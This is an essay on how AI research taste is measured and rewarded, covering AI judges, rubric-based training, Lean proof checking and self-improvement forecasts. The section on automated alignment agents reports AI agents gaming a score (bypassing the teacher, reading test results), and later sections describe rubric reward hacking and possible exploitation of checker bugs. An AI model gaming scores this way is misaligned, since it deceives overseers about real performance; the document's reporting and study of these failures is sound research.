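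The second set of moments also tested whether the judge simply favoured Claude. A judge with a very strong preference for Claude's suggestions would have chosen them more than 20% of the time in that set, but a mild preference could still have raised the 64%. The judge also had to guess where Claude's suggestions would have led, because nobody followed them.

A developer could use the same kind of judgment as a training signal, and a large AI company has plenty of sessions to apply it to. People would still supply much of the material, because researchers chose the problems, took the detours and corrected course in those sessions.

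### Agents with a score to improve

The same page describes a much more striking result, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports in detail. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

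$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}$$

The best possible result here is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible result is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000.

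The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they had not seen while developing it. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The agents supplied the ideas, but the feedback came from a server that scored each method automatically. People chose the problem and how to score the methods, and gave each agent a different starting point. When all the agents started from the same point, they soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had.

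People also had to catch cheating. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. When the task was to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by trying very many ideas cheaply. The quality of the score then matters more, because nine agents will find loopholes in it that two researchers would never have time to look for.

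### When judges make the same mistakes

If one AI judge is unreliable, the obvious solution is to ask several and take a vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much this helps by having models pick the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. They summarised a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

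$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges based on small open-weight models made errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a higher correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

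The majority vote of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the 92% average for a single judge. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

Wrong labels may explain some of this, since three good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but wrong labels would matter more for judges that rarely make mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models and specialised decision models repeated many of each other's mistakes, even in their more expensive versions.

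Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the strongest models from the same company and those from different ones. Adding weaker models provided more independent information. The mixed panel was right 71% of the time on a safety dataset, compared with 68% for the three strong models, but it was slightly less accurate than those three on the main dataset.

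Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. Building such a set is easy for questions with known answers, but not for untested research ideas.

### Do models favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

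The judges were not told which model had written each answer. Telling them reduced the bias slightly, to about 1.15 places on the questions used for that test, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. Scoring criteria didn't reduce the bias, which averaged 1.26 places without them. Ansari and colleagues suspect that models respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the evidence for self-preference reflects uncertainty. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, so it will sometimes vote for its own answer by chance. They therefore compared how often each judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer. With this control, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical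 significance.

Their models were much older than those Ansari and colleagues used, and uncertainty doesn't explain the newer results well. An uncertain judge ranks answers partly at random, which on average moves good ones down and bad ones up. This could explain why Qwen 3.8 ranked its own answers higher than other judges did, since those judges put them near the bottom. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, even though those judges put Claude Opus 5's answers near the top and GPT-5.6 Sol's near the middle.

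A model might also rank its own answer highly because it judges the medical claims in it to be correct. If those claims are wrong, self-preference is another form of shared error. Ansari and colleagues had no doctors rank the answers, so in some cases the model's ranking may have been right and the other judges' rankings wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate these cases. Larger models were better judges, but harmful self-preference remained, particularly on tasks the model had failed.

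How much self-preference matters depends on what the judge is comparing. In the training that Goel and colleagues used, all eight plans came from the same model, so an equal bonus for each would cancel out when the algorithm subtracted the group's average. A preference for particular habits or beliefs would still do harm, because some plans would reflect them more than others. Self-preference is a bigger problem when a Claude model compares Claude's suggestion with a researcher's. It may matter less for predictions about measurable results, since *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* found no self-preference.

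### Learning to please the grader

Even a small bias in a judge can distort training if a model trains against it for long enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. If one plan deserves 7 and another deserves 6 but gets two extra points for sounding thorough, training will favour the second.

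*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this by training a small model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model as grader. At regular intervals, it took the rubric criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that three leading models all marked as unmet.

| Grader | Subject | New credit that all three models rejected |
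|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

A common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but far fewer.

But a strong grader can't make up for a poor rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the three leading models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

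The likely reason is that 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a particular fact or a warning to see a doctor, and only about 9% was for avoiding faults. A rubric for research plans could easily have the same weakness, because it is easier to list what a good experiment contains than all the ways it could waste months of work.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or detect the exploitation of rubrics. Yang and colleagues remove a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep exploiting the same ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The developer has the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measures how likely it would be to write them without the rubric.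 When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria. The measure closely tracked the scores from the three leading models, but it can't show whether the criteria are the right ones.

Goel and colleagues saw the same problem in research planning. After about 120 training steps, the model's own grades kept rising but began to diverge from those of the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The plans were picking up unnecessary detail. On keeping costs and effort down, the model's own grades also rose, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell. The human experts' low feasibility ratings suggest that Claude 4 Sonnet's grades were right. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, a choice that Claude 4 Sonnet's grades helped them make.

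### How much expert time is left?

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to consult. Goel and colleagues say that anyone training such a model would need human experts for these checks.

This would still take far less time than having experts do all the grading. One pass through their 6,872 machine-learning goals, with eight plans for each, produces about 55,000 plans. At the pace of the human study, which allowed 45 minutes for two plans, experts would need about 20,600 hours to grade them all. The study took 225 hours, about 1% of that.

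Checking takes more expert time as improvements get smaller. The study had 300 comparisons and a margin of error of about five points, so it could easily detect a 70% preference but could not distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Detecting a 55% preference as clearly as the study detected 70% would take about 16 times as many comparisons, or 3,600 hours of expert time. A developer would also need to repeat the check whenever the model might have learned a new way to get high scores from its grader.

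## What supplies the feedback on problems nobody has solved?

Experts can spot-check a model's research plans because they know roughly what a good plan looks like. On an open problem, they have no answer to compare the model's attempts with, but the model still needs feedback on which attempts succeeded. In mathematics, a computer program can provide that feedback.

### How a proof checker rewards an unknown proof

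Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It checks a proof of a conjecture that has been open for a century the same way it checks a school exercise.

*OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes an early use of such checks in training. OpenAI had a language model write Lean proofs of high-school competition problems. OpenAI added each new proof the model found to the training data, and the improved model then proved harder statements.

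Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof. The checker picks out the proof, the developer trains the model on it, and the model gets better at proving similar theorems. This works even if nobody has read the proof or knew that the theorem was true.

Even a good AI judge would be far less useful here. If it wrongly accepted only 1% of failed attempts, it would pass about ten false proofs for every real one. A proof checker accepts practically no false proofs, so the training data stays clean however rarely the model succeeds. The model still has to succeed sometimes, so developers need statements of varying difficulty, but not their proofs.

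The programmer Dan Abramov, who calls himself a "math noob", showed how little mathematics the user of such a system needs. As Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, recounts, he asked Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The problem was a 50-year-old conjecture by John Conway about the system's whole numbers. It holds that if ab = cd, then there are whole numbers e, f, g and h such that

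$$a = ef,\quad b = gh,\quad c = eg,\quad d = fh$$

With ordinary numbers, 4 × 9 = 6 × 6, and the pieces are e = f = 2 and g = h = 3. Proving the general claim took Abramov a month of his free time and a very large number of tokens. He could run the checker even though he could not have judged the argument himself.

Abramov did need experts to judge whether his formal statement meant what mathematicians intended, because a checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written. If somebody defines a class of numbers incorrectly, so that no number belongs to it, then any claim about every number in the class is trivially true. A few people who knew both Lean and the field looked at his statement and thought it was right.

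The checker can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, another form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

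### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

The problem was already known to be worth solving, since it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof's origins go back to August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the work, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined how it related to earlier research.

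In a note on the final proof, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the plan of combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The argument relies on counting repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repetition with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have length √X, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge describes tens of such contributions.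 This is his own account of their joint work, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little reason to understate his own part.

The note's timeline starts on October 6, with a result OpenAI had announced, and ends on November 16. So the last stage took about six weeks and built partly on another company's AI-generated mathematics.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established its correctness within a day by confirming four things:

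- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

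*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files of code, all of which passed. One independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the entire proof.

Only the first of these steps depended on expert judgment, and the experts had to judge a short statement instead of the proof. A faulty definition would have been a serious problem, but many other results use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so people have many chances to notice a mistake.

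A proof can pass the checker without mathematicians understanding it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians hope the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere, but the checker doesn't show which of the 17 million lines those ideas are in.

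### One conjecture and 4,000 problems

Google DeepMind's result of December 2026 is smaller, and people contributed less to the argument. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we also allow multiples of √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity element when five copies are combined, and its size can be 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5.

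In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields. They made the same prediction for every odd prime. Mathematicians had proved the case of 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. DeepMind's agents proved that the average is 2.

*DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, generated the arguments. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026) names a second agent system, Aletheia2, and only one human collaborator, the number theorist Carlo Pagano, so any mathematical guidance came from him. Cogentic also wrote the Lean versions of the main theorems, which passed verification without added axioms. Unlike an AI judge, a proof checker has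 no self-preference, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement.

Cohen and Lenstra had posed the question and predicted a precise answer 42 years earlier, and mathematicians had learned from decades of failed attempts how valuable a proof would be. DeepMind therefore didn't need anyone to judge the problem's importance again.

OpenAI's release of October 6 was a much larger experiment. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people can't have supplied many ideas during the work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

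At least one important result was an exception. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip covering a quarter of the region that mathematicians had been unable to exclude. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours.

Checking was less uniform than for the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues count 42% of the results as having a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some results also depended on others in the release. For example, the answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether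 an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, used two other results from the same day.

Without Lean, a mathematician who spent a week on each of the 722 papers would need almost 14 years to check them all. Lean greatly reduces the reading. For an earlier OpenAI release, from August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found that someone checking the translation into Lean had to read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages.

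Of the 372 problems, 90 come from a list of the 500 most important open problems, but AI models compiled that ranking. To judge how much the strongest results mattered, Leech and colleagues turned to mathematicians' reactions, which did not all agree. One commentator saw little originality in the zeta-function proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed, and wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved six weeks later.

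### Answers that can be tested directly

A computer can check answers to some open problems without a formal proof. For example, an elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. To set a record, a researcher presents a curve and a list of solutions. A computer confirms that each one satisfies the equation and that none can be built from the others. This shows that the rank is at least the number of solutions listed.

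Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for a curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo complained about the credit, saying that somebody had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to show that they exploited work by Elkies and a collaborator, Zev Klagsbrun. His remark was passed on in October by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematicians' social network.

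The computer could confirm the new record regardless of how the curve was found. But a developer who wants to know whether a model can invent search methods would draw the wrong conclusion from the record alone. An expert who knew the older work had to identify where the method came from.

Cryptography offers a similar test, because an attack can fail visibly. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, as Anthropic describes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Halving key strength halves the exponent, so a key that once took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

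Researchers can try an attack like this on smaller keys and see whether the work grows as predicted. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, so the people best placed to defend it accepted the result. Here too, choosing the target required little taste from the model. People who propose a standard invite others to attack it, and the standard's importance depends on how many people might use it.

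A result in particle physics shows the opposite division of labour. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes work with OpenAI on how gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, scatter off one another. Physicists had long assumed that a certain class of scattering amplitudes were zero. The human researchers identified a special case where they aren't, and calculated the first few examples by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these long expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the team checked it against equations that any correct answer must satisfy.

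The formula was new even to experts, but they knew where to look. That was the more important insight in the work, because without it the model would have had nothing to simplify.

### Questions that only people can check

Most questions don't come with a test like these. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that even in mathematics, some open problems are hard to express in Lean, and that requiring a Lean proof would mix up a model's mathematical ability with its skill at translating proofs.

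For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to history. They used simple rules, AI judges and human reviewers to remove questions that were vague or too easy. Each candidate answer then had to pass a series of AI checks. For example, a model checked the answer for factual and logical errors and inferred from the answer alone which question it addressed. If the inferred question differed from the real one, the answer had probably missed the point. Answers that passed went to a public website where experts could examine them.

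The method relies on a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The unsolved questions had no answer key, so Nie and colleagues developed the checks on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an imperfect substitute because some of its official answers are wrong.

The best model in 2025 passed the checks on only 15% of the 500 questions, about 75, and people confirmed that some of those answers were correct. If a model answered ten of the 500 correctly, and the checks accepted 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, they would pass eight right answers and about 25 wrong ones. That would be a poor training signal, but experts would have only about 33 answers to read instead of 500. The checks are therefore more useful for deciding what experts should read than for replacing them.

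First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, tested expert checking. Mathematicians from Stanford, Yale, Harvard and elsewhere contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. Each problem was therefore effectively unsolved for a model, although at least one person knew an answer.

OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems for a week and at first believed six of the model's solutions were correct. After comments from the organisers and other mathematicians, it concluded that one was wrong. OpenAI employs strong mathematicians, so the mistake shows how convincing a false proof can be.

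*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia also solved six problems, by the majority view of the experts who assessed its proofs. The experts disagreed about one of them. A proof written in ordinary language can leave out steps that one reader finds obvious and another considers a gap. Lean would settle that disagreement by rejecting the proof until somebody filled in the missing steps. A trained verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 can also look for gaps, but it may consistently miss certain kinds.

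First Proof also showed why an outsider needs to see the prompts. For a problem about networks, OpenAI suggested a particular kind of "barrier" argument in its prompt and warned the model that it would have to think hard about the set-up. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, calls this a very specific hint. An expert who picks the right technique has done part of the research, but the model would get the same credit for a correct proof with or without the hint.

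### Questions that need a laboratory

In laboratory science, answering a question often requires a new experiment, and thinking for longer can't replace it, however good the checker is. For example, if no one has measured how a liver cell responds to a drug, the answer may not follow from anything in the literature. In that case, the data processing inequality rules out getting it from text alone.

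Guan, Peltz and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue, and no good drug for it existed. The Stanford team used Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. They asked it about epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes themselves. It proposed three kinds of protein to target with existing drugs. Gary Peltz, who led the work, chose two other targets himself.

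The team then tested the drugs on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. Drugs against Peltz's two targets did not help.

Two successes out of three is a remarkable rate for drug research, but the sample is very small, and five targets are far too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. Liver organoids are also much simpler than patients. Still, the comparison judged the drugs by how the tissue responded, which avoids the common problem of judging AI-proposed hypotheses by how well they are argued.

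Experts shaped the result before the first experiment. They chose to work on fibrosis, narrowed the search to epigenetic changes, and had an organoid system that could measure scarring. Narrowing the search may have raised the success rate considerably, because an expert who asks only about a mechanism they suspect is involved in a disease has already discarded most of the bad options.

Experts were also needed to judge what was new, because the laboratory could measure scarring but not novelty. Steven O'Reilly of Alcyomics, a British biotechnology company, told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. If he is right, the experiment shows that the system can find promising treatments in the literature, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the system can go beyond what specialists know.

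Laboratory feedback is also slower than feedback in mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day. A cell experiment takes days or weeks and uses up materials, so a model that learned only from its own laboratory results would get few of them. Choosing which hypotheses to test therefore matters much more than in mathematics.

### The work that experts still did

Experts did not have to supply the answer in any of these cases, and often they did not have to supply the main idea either. Where a proof checker was available, they did not have to grade the answer. Translating mathematics into Lean used to take specialists years, but it no longer needs much human labour. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a known result, in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem, occasional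 comments on priorities and some encouragement. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's.

Cheap attempts also replaced some of the judgment involved in choosing problems. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and see which ones were solved, instead of asking experts which ones had what Hamming called a reasonable attack. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the entire search cost between $400,000 and $4 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

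Experts might not have chosen the right 372 problems anyway. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

But trying everything only shows which problems a model can solve. Somebody also has to decide which ones are worth solving, and the models relied heavily on people for this. Epoch AI (2026) built a test from the problems of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of them, and had Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, select 68. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal and would interest many people in the field. He had to choose only once, because each problem is stated in Lean and a program can grade any number of attempts.

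Mathematicians also supplied the famous problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem. Riemann, Cohen, Lenstra and Erdős posed their problems long before anyone could train a model on them.

This doesn't prove that only people can choose good problems. Claude picked Abramov's conjecture, after he had picked the field, and it found its August result on the zeta function while trying to prove something else. But a mathematician had already posed the conjecture, and two mathematicians examined how the August result fitted with earlier work. In a fairer test, models would pose new problems, and mathematicians would compare them with new problems from their colleagues without knowing who or what posed each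 one.

Experts may also need to spend more time understanding results as proofs become easier to produce. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and, most valuably in his view, finding the right proof instead of the first one. A proof checker can't grade this work, because it accepts a 17-million-line proof and a ten-page proof of the same theorem equally. A developer could reward shorter proofs automatically, but the shortest proof doesn't always show why a theorem is true or suggest what to try next.

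## What would scarce expert judgment mean for the speed of AI progress?

Choosing what to try next affects the speed of AI research because every experiment uses computing power that another experiment could have used. Suppose a company has enough GPUs for 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them produce useful results. If its researchers chose experiments twice as well, 20 would be useful, the same gain as doubling the number of GPUs. Faster coding can't provide that gain once the GPUs are always busy.

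Forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself depend on how quickly models' research taste improves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste as a separate skill, so it estimates when AI will automate AI research but not how fast progress will be afterwards.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress in three stages. First, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. Next, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. Finally, AI improves itself, possibly up to superintelligence, where it is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

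The model measures taste by the value of the experiments a researcher selects. Its developers estimate that the best researcher's experiments are about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. In the model, an AI's taste grows with its effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Nobody had measured that growth directly, so the developers inferred it from how quickly AI had improved from weak to strong human performance on other measures.

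Better taste leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so improve taste again. This loop needs no extra GPUs, but ideas get harder to find, which slows it. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency triples the research effort needed for the next one. If taste doubles in the meantime, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If taste quadruples, it takes only 3/4 as long, and progress keeps accelerating. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

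With the 2025 settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

### Putting TasteVal into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Model's assumed rate of improvement in taste with the rate they had measured on TasteVal. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability. Under the August 2026 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the model, taste doubled about every 8 points.

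| Result over 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration through taste alone | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. They assume the recent trend continues, and that taste improves as fast in a large company's research as it does on small tasks with one GPU and quick, clean scores. They also assume the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. The last assumption looks the weakest, because Hall and Myers found that the newest models still mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading political scientist.

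The measured rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo used, so TasteVal's data are compatible with no change to his forecast.

The model's developers reacted cautiously to early results from the same research. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, an increase of about 10%. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher. Substituting TasteVal's rate makes taste improve about 74% faster per point than Kokotajlo assumed.

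A short calculation shows why the rate matters so much. If taste doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

Doubling every 3 months, the recent pace on TasteVal, means growth of 16 times in a year, compared with about 1.8 times at the pace before December 2025, when doubling took 14 months. The interval around the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of between 133 times and 5 times.

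Sixteenfold growth would raise Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier from 2.3 to about 37. At that multiplier, a model would need about 65 minutes of GPU time to reach a result that took the experts 40 hours. Claude Fable 5.1's experiments averaged about 100 minutes each, so the new model would have to match the experts before finishing one experiment of that length. The gain would be more in speed than in quality, since TasteVal's final scores have grown much more slowly.

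### A second forecast

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power or more researchers. In their model, this requires each extra point on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current figure at about 9%, based on how much AI engineers say AI tools speed them up, and think it has been rising.

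Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck, but they don't estimate its effect. Jaffe and Sherburn add taste to the calculation. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes computing power for experiments about 15% more valuable. If AI also directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers.

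If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, progress doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range. So a continuing need for expert judgment could keep the acceleration from lasting, even if models' own taste keeps improving quickly.

### Is effective compute enough?

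The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland expects that modelling data separately would make his forecast somewhat slower. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

There is a reasonable case for using a single number to describe how compute improves a model's ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times as much effective compute raises ability by about one standard deviation on the human scale. Part of the evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams, but exams have answer keys, so they are weak evidence about judgment on open questions.

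Several results suggest that effective compute does not fully determine taste, because equally capable models can differ in taste if they have learned from different data. After training on citation records, Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.4 at predicting which papers would be cited more. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 13 models, the weakest model with records of past experiments slightly outperformed the strongest model without them.

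A single model can also do well on one part of taste and badly on another. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as the best experts on TasteVal but scored 51% on TASTE, where random guessing would score 50%. TASTE's labels are noisy and reflect researchers' preferences, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5 can't judge a proposal. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that general capability alone doesn't determine a model's taste.

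Some of what looks like exceptional research taste may be knowledge of experimental results. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that top researchers know the outcomes of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. A developer without these results could not get them by training a larger model on public text, and would have to repeat the experiments or hire someone who knows the outcomes.

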